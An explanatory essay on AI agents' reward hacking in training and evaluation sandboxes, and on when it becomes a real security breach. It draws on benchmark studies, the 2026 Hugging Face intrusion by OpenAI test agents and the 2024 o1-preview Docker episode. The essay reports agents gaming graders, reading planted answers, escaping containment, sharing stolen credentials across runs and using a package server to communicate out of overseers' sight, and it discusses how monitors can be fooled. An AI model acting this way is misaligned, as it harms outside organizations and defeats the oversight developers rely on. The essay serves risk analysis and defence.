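# Training-environment exploits that are also genuine security breaches

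## When cheating in a test becomes a security breach

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many small steps using tools, typically a command line and a file editor. Developers train and test agents in computer environments that score the result automatically. Agents sometimes find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Usually the only harm is that a benchmark score comes out too high or training strengthens a bad habit. Since 2024, however, agents have in a few cases reward hacked by using real computers they had no permission to use. In the best-known case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

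That break-in prompted a simulation study, *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), about the point at which an agent gaming a metric escapes containment and reaches an organization that had no part in the test. Identifying that point in a real case requires some knowledge of how the tests work and a definition of a breach that doesn't include every kind of cheating.

### How an agent is trained and scored

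*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical setup for training a model to repair software. Each task is a written description of a bug in an existing code project. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for editing text. It works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep its actions from affecting anything outside. This sandbox is a container, a lightweight kind of isolation in which the agent's processes still share the host computer's operating-system kernel. One attempt at a task, from start to score, is called an episode or run and can last up to 100 turns. A scorer, or grader, then runs the project's tests, and the agent earns a reward if they pass.

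The model attempts each task several times (five, in one of the team's experiments). The training algorithm, a form of reinforcement learning, compares the rewards and adjusts the model to do more of what it did in the better-scoring attempts. Because the algorithm uses only the reward, it reinforces a shortcut that passes the tests as much as a real fix. An evaluation uses the same setup but does not change the model.

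Sandboxes usually have some connection to outside systems. OpenAI says its sandboxes limit what code a model can run and what it can affect outside the test, and for some tasks it turned off internet access. But software work often requires installing packages that other people wrote, so OpenAI gave the agents access to Artifactory, an internal package server. An agent without internet access could therefore still reach one real machine that other agents also used.

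Some tests measure hacking skill directly. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organizers hide a secret string, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable system, and the agent submits the string to show that it got in. The agent is supposed to break in, but it may attack only what the exercise's scope lists. A scorer that checks only the string will give full marks even if the agent got it by attacking something outside that scope.

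### Passing without doing the work

Suppose the task is to repair a function that should sort a list of numbers, and the scorer applies this check to the output:

```python
def passes(output):
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(output, output[1:]))
```

The check confirms that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A correct sorting function passes, but a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list also passes, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

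*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried an automatic repair system on a faulty sorting program, the system made the program always return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scorer then gave perfect marks to that program and all its competitors.

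Modern tests are longer, but they still accept some wrong solutions. Liu and colleagues started with 17,861 software tasks that had passed the usual quality check, in which the tests must fail on the broken code and succeed on the official repair. A plausible but wrong repair still earned full reward on 5,351 of them (30%).

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs, such as processing data and searching logs, in sandboxes without a network connection. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the right answers, and rule-based checks searched each run's log of commands and file accesses for exploits. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract matching records from a 50-megabyte log. It listed the directory, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied them out in two steps, while doing the task honestly took about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero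 had to train a small prediction model. Instead, it read the checking program, worked out that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

Exploit rates ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. Thaman then made the tasks harder to complete honestly but left the shortcuts unchanged, and every model's rate rose. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached 22.3%. The two Claude models rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%, though the samples are too small for either figure to mean much alone.

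Those models date from 2024 and 2025. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested the mid-2026 generation in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They planted a folder containing the reference solution and the tests in each of 89 command-line tasks and logged every access to it. When given no warning, five models opened the planted files in 23% to 48% of runs. With a general instruction to avoid unintended shortcuts, the rate fell to between 12% and 25% for four of them but rose from 48% to 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

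The difference between these figures and Thaman's should not be read as a trend, because the bait was easier to find here and the count includes agents that disclosed what they had done. In one final report, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. Still, cheating inside the sandbox is clearly routine, and it persists even where it earns no reward. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software jobs, 13.8% of 1,300 runs contained some attempt at an exploit, and the defences stopped every attempt from earning reward.

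### What makes it a breach

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists three properties to protect in its glossary entry for *information security*. Confidentiality means that only people authorized to see information can see it. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it. Availability means that people can reliably get and use it when they need to. A stolen password file is a loss of confidentiality, a doctored record is a loss of integrity, and a crashed server is a loss of availability.

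NIST's *security incident* entry includes a definition from US law, which covers any occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardizes one of those properties "without lawful authority". The entry also counts violations of acceptable-use policies. Taken literally, that would make nearly all reward hacking a security incident if the test's rules prohibited cheating, which is too broad to be useful here. NIST's *breach* entry is too narrow, since it mostly concerns personal or otherwise sensitive information and would exclude a case where agents only took a server offline.

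A working definition has to sit between the two. A security breach, in what follows, is unauthorized access to, control of or disruption of a real system that a boundary exists to protect. Three questions pick it out:

1. Did the action cross a boundary that protects something besides the score?
2. Did it lack the authority of whoever owns what lies on the other side?
3. Did it give the agent access to a real resource, or control of it, or disrupt it?

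An event is a breach only if the answer to all three questions is yes. The questions deliberately leave out intent. NIST's entry for *compromise* likewise covers both intentional and unintentional disclosure, modification and destruction. A server crash disrupts the people who depend on the server whether the agent wanted to harm them or wanted a better score, so one can classify the event without settling what a model's motives were, or whether it has any.

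A 1997 tournament illustrates these questions. A graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin had programs compete at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One student entered a neural network produced by simulated evolution. According to Lehman and colleagues, the network's way of encoding moves let it choose extremely distant squares, and it evolved to open with such a move because doing so won many games. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

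Exhausting the opposing programs' memory with a distant move was an attack on availability, but it wasn't a security breach. The move was legal, the opposing programmers had entered their programs to be played against, and the only harm was a lost match. Thaman's benchmark has a category for the modern equivalent, attempts to crash or stall the scorer, and their effects also stay inside the sandbox. Exhausting the memory of a server that other people relied on would be an ordinary denial-of-service attack.

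### From a test file to someone else's server

The table applies the questions to five actions, from the most contained to the least.

| What the agent does | Boundary protects more than the score? | Owner's authority missing? | Real resource affected? | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a test file in its own sandbox | No | Only if the rules forbid it | No | No |
| Reads an answer left in the version history | No | Only if the rules forbid it | No | No |
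| Uses an unintended service on the test host | Depends what else the host does | Yes, though nothing blocked the way | Yes, the host | Borderline |
| Takes over a company's shared server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enters an outsider's system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Editing a test file can do some harm, because training on the false score teaches the model to do it again. But the developers let the agent write in the workspace that holds the file, and nobody else depends on what is in that workspace.

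Version history is currently the most conspicuous shortcut. Programmers keep a log of every change to a project, and a task built from an old bug may come with the log of how someone later fixed it. One agent in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) searched the log for the bug report's number and found the official fix before editing any code. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language-model judges to audit runs that had passed SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software repairs. They confirmed cheating on 73% of the tasks that Claude Fable 5 had passed and 68% of those that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed. Version history was one of the main routes. For the successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 11% and 0%. The team had not held the test settings constant and did not attribute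 the drop to better alignment.

In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), deleting the later history lowered one model's success rate by 8 percentage points and raised no model's. This is a serious problem for measuring how good these models are, but it is not a security problem, because the answer was secret only for the sake of the score and the people who built the environment had left it in the agent's own workspace.

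Reaching outside the sandbox does not necessarily make cheating a security breach either. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, describe a task in which the agent had to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. It found the task's public repository on the internet, downloaded the hidden answer files and reformatted them, and received full marks. The agent cheated, but its network connection was open and anyone could have downloaded the files.

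Cheating is harder to distinguish from a security breach when an agent acts on the systems that run the test. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview was given a capture-the-flag challenge whose target had failed to start, and it got the flag through a misconfigured service on the test host. The host was a real computer, and its designers had not meant the agent to control anything on it, but it was also part of the test's infrastructure.

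*Incident-Arena* (2026) mentions an agent that exploited a flaw in an early version of a task to run its own code on the grading machine. Whether this was a security breach depends more on what the machine graded and stored than on how clever the exploit was. The harm ends with a false score if the machine graded only that task. But if it also graded other people's runs, or held their answer keys, the agent had gained control of something that others relied on, and calling it a breach seems right.

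*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that agents probed the platform in 25 training environments. In one of these, a capture-the-flag environment, they did so in 23 of 146 sessions. Some agents tried to kill the program that executed their commands, and others moved system libraries. The developers found no case in which an agent obtained credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems). As long as each sandbox is separate, an agent that wrecks its own disrupts only its own episode.

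Taking over a shared server is clearly a security breach. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents compromised the Artifactory package server and caused an outage in early July 2026. This was a breach even though OpenAI both owned the server and ran the tests, because it had only allowed its agents to fetch packages from the server. Hugging Face had given no permission at all. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that took part in the investigation, counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face.

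### Access that somebody granted

The questions are least useful when an agent uses access it was given. Suppose developers give it an administrator's password so that it can restart a stalled program, and it uses the password to open the grader's database. The agent has bypassed no access control, but one version of NIST's definition of a breach includes authorized users who act for an unauthorized purpose, and by that standard opening the database counts. However, test designers seldom write down what the access is for, so the agent has to infer it from a task description that mentions only the goal.

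Written instructions help less than one would hope. In one run by Roth and colleagues, the model GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of the planted folder. It had already run the scripts inside, and it reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but not running them. A human contractor who argued this way would convince nobody. But a contractor and client share many unwritten understandings about what a permission is for, and it is unclear how many of these a developer can count on an agent to share.

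In May 2026, two months before the outage, agents with access to OpenAI's package server for installing software began using it to pass messages to one another, although OpenAI intended most of them to work in isolation. Isolation matters for oversight as well as scoring, since a developer who thinks it is watching separate agents may miss what they do together. The server was real, but it is less clear that the agents lacked authority, because OpenAI had given them access to the service. "Misuse" fits better than "breach" until the point where agents took control of the server, though the earlier messaging could also be called a breach under a stricter reading.

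An agent may be unable to tell whether the resources it affects are real. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes tests in which Gray Swan, an AI security company, gave a model named Beam staged tasks that it could finish honestly or by crossing a declared line. Beam took a shortcut that harmed third parties in 3 of 5 episodes when the environment contained a weakly protected administrator credential, and in 3 of 5 when the only way forward was to overwrite a shared package registry. In a capture-the-flag exercise, it stayed within scope in all five episodes when it could solve the exercise that way, but left scope in 4 of 5 when the only route to the flag was out of scope.

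Five episodes per condition is very little data, and none of this was a breach because the third parties were simulated. The same commands sent to a real registry would have been a breach. The difference was how Gray Swan had built the environment, so a model with no recorded breaches may respect boundaries, or it may have reached only simulated systems so far.

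## Why averaging limits the harm of cheating but not of a breach

Even if developers knew exactly how often a model misbehaves, the same rate could be a minor problem for cheating and a serious one for a breach. An agent that cheats in 1 run out of 10,000 slightly inflates its score and leaves its developers with a task to repair. But if it copies a stranger's database in 1 run out of 10,000, the other 9,999 runs don't reduce the harm to that person.

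### How training dilutes a rare cheat

The training algorithm averages the adjustments from a whole batch of episodes before it changes the model. In a batch of 10,000, one successful cheat carries about one ten-thousandth of the weight.

That share is approximate, because algorithms that compare several attempts at the same task give more weight to rare successes. One common method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four of five attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of 0.5, but if only one passes, perhaps because the task was impossible and the agent cheated, that pass gets a weight of 2. A cheat on a hard task can therefore count four times as much as a routine success, but that is still a small share of 10,000 episodes.

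Frequency matters far more. If 3,000 of the 10,000 episodes contain the same cheat, they all push the model in the same direction, so averaging does not cancel the effect. The harm is statistical because it is small when few episodes contain the behaviour and grows as their share rises. The rates above 20% that Roth and colleagues measured would not average out.

Developers also have time to respond. Once someone notices a cheat in the transcripts, the team can fix the task, return to an earlier copy of the model if needed, and retrain. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, though that doesn't include any it has missed. After several incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use and turned the failures into new tests. Improving on those tests also led to safer behaviour in actual use.

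### The low-stakes condition

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this reasoning precise by calling a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. In such a situation, what matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers don't have to anticipate every difficult case, because a system that handles a new kind of case badly will do so only for a while.

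In the formal version, an AI makes a sequence of decisions, and the goal is for the total value it produces to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than

O(ρk√T)

The O means "at most some constant times this, once T is large". The other terms are:

- ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can cost. More exactly, it is a limit on the difference in expected value between any two outputs at one step, assuming that the AI behaves well at every later step.
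- k is the delay before retraining takes effect. What happens at decision t can improve the model only from decision t + k onward.
- T is the number of decisions.

The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. Christiano notes that the bound is useful only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

Because of the square root, the total loss allowed grows more slowly than the number of decisions. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and the constant set to 1, the total loss over a million decisions can be up to 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, it can be up to 100,000, or 0.001 per decision.

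The √T bound comes from a trade-off in how strongly the training algorithm reacts to each new piece of data. Reacting strongly corrects mistakes quickly but also fits noise, while reacting weakly leaves mistakes in place for longer. The best compromise leaves an error that grows with √T. The standard proof needs a loss function shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks don't have. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them on heuristic grounds, so the bound describes what good training should achieve but hasn't been proved for language models.

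A low-stakes situation isn't necessarily safe, either. Christiano points out that things could also go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. Similarly, averaging and retraining help with cheating only if a person or a scorer can eventually detect the cheat. If neither can, more retraining on the same rewards won't remove it.

### Why retraining can't undo a breach

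The definition of ρ assumes that the AI behaves well at every later step. A false test score then does almost no harm. But if an agent has published a company's passwords, perfect behaviour afterwards does not undo the leak. A breach therefore makes ρ large. The bound relies on retraining as the remedy, but retraining changes only what the model does next.

The delay k also does more harm, because developers run many episodes in parallel on the same version of a model. If one agent is inclined to attack something, many others may try before the next update.

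Training environments normally keep ρ small by starting each episode in a clean sandbox, so damage from the last episode no longer matters. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that reinforcement learning theory typically assumes either such a reset or an environment in which no action has irreversible effects. The effects of a breach, however, survive the reset.

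They propose a different objective for such cases. A standard learner tries to maximize the sum of its payoffs, and it counts as successful if its average shortfall per step goes to zero. A learner can meet that standard and still make many disastrous decisions. For example, 1,000 disasters in a million decisions is a failure rate of only 0.1%. If the number of disasters grows with the square root of the number of decisions, the rate falls toward zero even though the total grows without limit.

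In their version, the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at that step. The learner maximizes the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through the whole sequence without a catastrophe. Success means its total chance of catastrophe approaches that of a competent supervisor, so a falling average per step is not enough.

An agent can't learn to do this by trial and error alone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives a simple example in which an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which until it has tried one, and it can't undo that choice.

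Their solution is to let the agent ask a mentor. The 2024 paper shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about only a vanishing share of its decisions is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and its advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, the agent can perform almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar.

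Nobody has shown that these mathematical conditions hold for language models. Still, the results suggest that it matters whether an agent can ask or stop without failing the task, and agents in automated tests often can't. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes of the July break-in.

### The chance of at least one breach

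If one success can do the full harm, it makes sense to judge security by whether any attack succeeds. This single-breach logic has simple arithmetic behind it. Let p be the chance that one run ends in a breach. The run avoids a breach with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all avoid one with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, the chance of at least one breach is almost exactly 1 − e^(−pN). The product pN is the expected number of breaches, and when it equals 1, that chance is about 63%.

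*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking exercises after the break-in at Hugging Face. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems, a rate of about 1 run in 23,500. At this rate, a developer that makes 10,000 runs has a 35% chance of at least one breach, and one that makes 100,000 has a 99% chance.

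These percentages are less certain than they look. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same company, so they are closer to one event than to four. Counting three incidents instead of six runs gives a rate of 1 in 47,000, and the chances drop to 19% and 88%. Three incidents are also very few to extrapolate from, and a standard 95% confidence interval puts the chance for 10,000 runs between 4% and 46%.

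All six runs depended on one kind of misconfiguration. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but the exercise machines were connected. So p is not a fixed property of the models. It was surely much higher than 1 in 23,500 in an exercise where the model could reach a real company with the right name. This particular route disappears once someone closes the connection, so using the rate to predict the next 100,000 runs assumes that the connection stays open.

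In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, consisting of one run, among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. That makes seven runs in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. The rate in the smaller set of runs is nearly 3,000 times higher, although both rates rest on almost the same breaches. The smaller set is the better guide for a developer planning more hacking exercises on similar infrastructure, but it would be far too pessimistic for one that trains agents to fill in spreadsheets.

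It is hard to find out how large N gets in practice. *Learning to Cheat* (Doyhenard, 2026) reports that OpenAI mentioned, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, running over 7 billion agent trajectories in a few weeks. This appears to be a misunderstanding. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the speaker, Eric Wallace, as saying "over 7 billion logs we've looked at" when describing how OpenAI used AI models to investigate the incident. One run can produce many logs, so the figure measures how much material OpenAI reviewed, not how many runs there were.

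Anthropic's 481 million transcripts are a better indication of scale, though they include separate logs for subagents, helpers that an agent launches to do part of its work. The table shows what different rates would imply if runs were independent.

| Chance of a breach per run | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs | 1 million runs | 481 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 23,500 (six runs) | 35% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
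| 1 in 47,000 (three incidents) | 19% | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 38% |

A cheat that occurred once in a billion episodes would not matter, but a developer working at the scale in the last column would still face a real chance of a breach at that rate.

### When runs are not independent

One can drop the assumption of independence by redefining p. Let p₁ be the chance that the first run breaches, p₂ the chance that the second does if the first didn't, and so on, as Plaut and colleagues do for catastrophes. The chance of at least one breach is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N), however the runs are related. But these chances may now rise or fall from run to run.

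When many sandboxes share a flaw, the chance of at least one breach tends to be lower than for independent runs with the same average breach rate. Suppose a developer uses one sandbox design for every run, and there is a 10% chance that the design has a serious flaw, which 1 run in 100 would exploit. The average breach rate, p, is then 1 in 1,000, and the formula for independent runs gives a 63% chance of a breach in 1,000 runs. The real chance is only about 10%, because no run can cause a breach if the design lacks the flaw. If the design has the flaw, the developer should expect about ten breaches. Breaches are therefore clustered, though their average number is the same as for independent runs.

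The four Claude runs that attacked the same company fit this pattern. The pattern also makes a clean record more reassuring, at least until a more capable model can find what earlier ones missed.

Shared discoveries have the opposite effect, since each run can make the next more likely to succeed. When one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, it posted them on the package server, so agents in other runs no longer had to search for credentials.

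*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that summarizes the investigation's findings, gives a total of 1,206 agents involved, including the 700 or so attackers. At Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500, it would take about 16 million independent runs to produce 700 breaches, but OpenAI was testing only thousands of agents. The comparison is crude because the models and exercises were different, but no plausible adjustment for those differences would explain the attacks as 700 separate accidents.

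Episodes were dependent even across models. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting a sandbox after each episode doesn't make the next episode independent if the agent has stored its progress elsewhere.

### Several layers, and one alarm

Preventing even a single breach can be feasible, because an attacker usually has to get past several barriers. An agent may have to get out of its container, then past the network controls, then into the target. If each barrier stops all but 1 run in 1,000, and the barriers fail independently, only 1 run in a billion gets through all three. In 10,000 runs, the chance of a breach is about 1 in 100,000.

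This calculation assumes that every agent starts from the beginning. If agents can leave notes, one run can get past the first barrier, a later run can start from there and get past the second, and so on. Each barrier then holds for about 1,000 runs on average, and the chance that all three have fallen after 10,000 runs is 99.7%, even though the barriers are exactly as strong as before. OpenAI reports that its agents did "pick up where others left off", and this probably affects the risk more than the skill of any one agent.

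Barriers can also share a weakness. In the July case, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through the package server, which had its own connection. The sandbox and the network controls were nominally separate layers, but both left the package server within reach. OpenAI concluded that controls need to be independent of one another, and their failure rates multiply only if they are.

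Detection can shift the odds in the defender's favour. If an attack takes 20 steps and each has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, the attacker has only a 12% chance of finishing unnoticed. Each Claude run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left many opportunities to notice something.

But an alarm helps only if somebody acts on it in time. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board. They didn't recognize what they had found, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert that ended the activity came on July 19, six days after the main intrusion at Hugging Face.

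Repeated chances to detect an attack may also give less protection than their number suggests. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the most worrying of the company's incidents. The model had repeatedly asserted that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this claim as true. A monitor that makes this mistake at the first step will probably make it again at the twentieth, in which case 20 steps offer little more protection than one.

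### Severity and repair

Counting breaches treats them all as equal, which they aren't. In the incident Anthropic judged the worst of the three in its first count, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a harmful software package was publicly available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, a model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. These incidents are serious, but none is a catastrophe in the everyday sense.

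Developers therefore still need expected loss, which is the chance of each kind of breach multiplied by its cost, added up over all runs. Unlike the chance of at least one breach, this sum doesn't depend on whether the runs are independent. Forlini reports that OpenAI used 3 million hours of processor time to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that infrastructure experts valued this time at between $4 million and $15 million, with about $7 million as a reasonable guess. At 1 breach in 23,500 runs, a $7 million breach would cost about $300 per run. This figure is rough at best, because it combines one company's costs with another's breach rate and leaves out the victims' losses. But a developer can compare such a figure with the price of better isolation.

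Expected loss is much less useful when a few rare outcomes account for most of it. If 1 breach in 1,000 does 10,000 times as much damage as a typical one, the average breach does 11 times as much damage as a typical one. A developer with six breaches on record would almost certainly have seen only typical ones, and would underestimate the average by a factor of 11. This problem hardly arises with cheating, since a false score can do only limited damage before somebody corrects it.

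Some breaches are also reversible, depending partly on which of the three security properties listed by NIST they damage. Lost availability is often the easiest to restore. OpenAI had a rebuilt package server running within a day of taking the damaged one offline. Restoring integrity takes longer, because responders have to find everything the attacker changed. Lost confidentiality is the hardest to repair, because an organization can't recall copied records, though it can replace a stolen password.

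The harm from a breach also depends on the speed of the response. The package registry's security systems removed the harmful package after an hour, but by then the model had collected a security company's credentials and could use them to reach more of the company's systems. If the company had replaced the credentials immediately, the same breach would have done much less harm.

In Christiano's terms, fast repair lowers ρ. A crashed internal server that a team rebuilds overnight is close to a low-stakes event, even though it meets the definition of a breach. The case for treating breaches differently from cheats is strongest when the harm is large and permanent.

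### What a clean record can show

For harm of that kind, a version of single-breach logic still holds despite the objections. Developers need to consider the total chance of a severe breach across everything they run, including what agents can pass from one run to the next, rather than rely on a low rate per run. This is true even if not every breach is a disaster and not every defence eventually fails.

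To keep the chance of a severe breach below 1% over 100 million independent runs, the per-run probability p has to be below 1 in 10 billion. Testing can't establish a rate that low. If a developer observes n independent runs and no breach, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. Showing that p is below 1 in 10 billion would take about 30 billion clean runs, 300 times as many as the developer was planning to make.

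The assurance has to come from somewhere else, such as a sandbox that has no route to an outside system whatever the agent tries. Relying on the design avoids the need for billions of trials, but the running system has to match the design. Anthropic and its evaluation partner didn't know that their exercise machines were connected to the internet. The chance of a mistake like that is part of p, and that kind of mistake accounted for every breach in Anthropic's count.

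## A broken test container: OpenAI's o1-preview, 2024

A misconfiguration also made the earliest well-known case possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), a report on the model's safety tests published with the release on September 12, describes how the model captured the flag in a hacking exercise whose target had never started.

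### What the model did

OpenAI tested its models on more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions. The models could use the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. They had 12 attempts at each challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. The o1-preview in this episode was a "pre-mitigation" research version, without the additional safety training that OpenAI gave the released model.

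The challenge was to find and exploit a flaw in software running in a separate container. OpenAI had picked its challenges partly because their environments worked, but a bug in the test infrastructure kept this container from starting. When the model couldn't connect, it suspected a fault in DNS, the system that translates machine names into network addresses, and scanned the network for the missing container.

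Instead, the model found the host, a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that ran the test's containers. A misconfiguration had left the interface for managing these containers open to the challenge network. The model used this interface to list the containers, identified the broken one and briefly tried to find out why it hadn't started. When it couldn't fix the problem, it started a new copy of the container with a command that printed the flag, then read the flag from the container's log.

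The model used the host without permission when it tried to repair the broken container, but it had not yet cheated. If the repair had worked, the model could have attacked the software as intended and earned an honest score. It cheated when it printed the flag, because this skipped the work that the flag was supposed to prove. An agent can therefore take control of a machine before it cheats, while it is still trying to make a test run properly.

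None of this took much hacking skill. The final version of o1-preview solved 43.0% of the high-school challenges, none of the college-level ones and 7.3% of the professional ones, and the pre-mitigation version did about as well. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as Low, the lowest of its four levels. That rating covered the ability to exploit real-world vulnerabilities, so it could not indicate what a model with mediocre hacking skills would do if it found a management interface that accepted ordinary administrator commands.

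### Why the interface amounts to control of the host

The containers ran on Docker, a widely used program for creating and managing them. Docker's central component is the daemon, a background process that starts, stops and configures containers on the host. The model had found the daemon's API, a set of commands that other programs can send to control it.

Docker's security documentation explains why only trusted users should control the daemon. The daemon normally runs as root, the account with full power over a Linux machine, and it can share any of the host's directories with a container. Someone who can send it commands can therefore start a container with access to the host's entire file system and change any file from inside. They don't need the administrator's password or a flaw in Docker, because the daemon already has the necessary privileges and sharing directories is an intended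 feature. An optional "rootless" mode reduces those privileges.

The documentation also warns that a firewall may block other machines from the API while containers on the same host can still reach it. An operator who checks only from outside could conclude that the API is closed, even if an agent being tested in one of those containers has access. OpenAI didn't say exactly how its own misconfiguration arose.

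The response to a later flaw in Docker Desktop, the version people install on their own computers, gives some idea of how seriously security engineers take this kind of access. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-9074 Detail* (2025), the flaw let containers reach the API without permission, control other containers and create new ones. Docker rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, and warned users that a malicious container could launch further containers, which might expose their files on the host.

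The score doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's test machine, since the danger on a personal computer comes largely from the owner's files. But o1-preview had the same kind of access and used it in one of the ways the notice describes, by launching another container.

### Whether it escaped

On launch day, OpenAI researcher Max Schwarzer described the episode as a favourite moment from the system card. In a post that appears in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model 'cheated' on an impossible test*, Schwarzer wrote that the model "broke out of its host VM to restart it and find the flag". ZME Science also reported that the model had broken out of its virtual machine, but called the breakout benign. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of an agent exploiting its environment.

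OpenAI's own account is much less alarming. The company says its test infrastructure did not rely on container-host separation or the virtual machine boundary for security, and that the infrastructure "remained secure as it was designed to".

In July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, a commenter on the blog post *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* went further. The commenter believed that all earlier surprises in hacking evaluations had stayed within the implied rules of a typical capture-the-flag exercise, and that the attack on Hugging Face was the first that would have been a real crime if a human had done it.

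Schwarzer's wording is wrong on one point. The API ran on the virtual machine that hosted the containers. By reaching that machine from the container network, the model crossed the boundary between the containers and their host. To break out of the virtual machine, it would have had to reach the physical computer underneath or another system outside, and OpenAI reports nothing like that.

Marchand and colleagues count an escape only when a model reads a file on the host, outside every container. The flag that o1-preview read came from a copy of the challenge container. By their standard, the model had gained the means to escape, but OpenAI's account does not report that it used them.

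The commenter's reading has a different weakness. A capture-the-flag exercise invites attacks on the target, but it's a stretch to say it also invites contestants to take over the organizers' server. A human contestant who did this and submitted the flag would probably be disqualified. The commenter is right, though, that ownership matters a lot. OpenAI owned the host and could have authorized everything the model did there, whereas it could not have authorized an attack on Hugging Face.

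The three questions that define a breach give a mixed result here:

- **Did the boundary protect something besides the score?** According to OpenAI, it had no security role. It may have kept other tests separate, since the model could list the containers running on the host, but OpenAI doesn't say what else was there.
- **Was the owner's authority missing?** Yes. OpenAI had left the API open by mistake, and an open door isn't permission. Its later judgment that the behaviour was harmless doesn't change what it had authorized at the time.
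- **Did the agent control a real resource?** Yes, in a small way. The host was virtual, but it was a working part of OpenAI's infrastructure and not a staged target, and the model ran a container of its own on it.

If OpenAI's answer to the first question is right, the episode was not quite a security breach. The model hacked its reward by taking unauthorized control of test infrastructure. "Escape" is a defensible word for getting from the container network to control of the host's containers, but it suggests that there was something outside for the model to harm, and there is no sign that there was.

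This verdict depends heavily on one sentence from OpenAI, whose own system was misconfigured. OpenAI didn't explain which other barriers protected its systems, so readers can't check how much an agent that tried to go further could have reached. The sentence is still plausible, because engineers who run hacking tools on purpose have good reason to assume that the inner layers will fail and to put the barrier they rely on further out.

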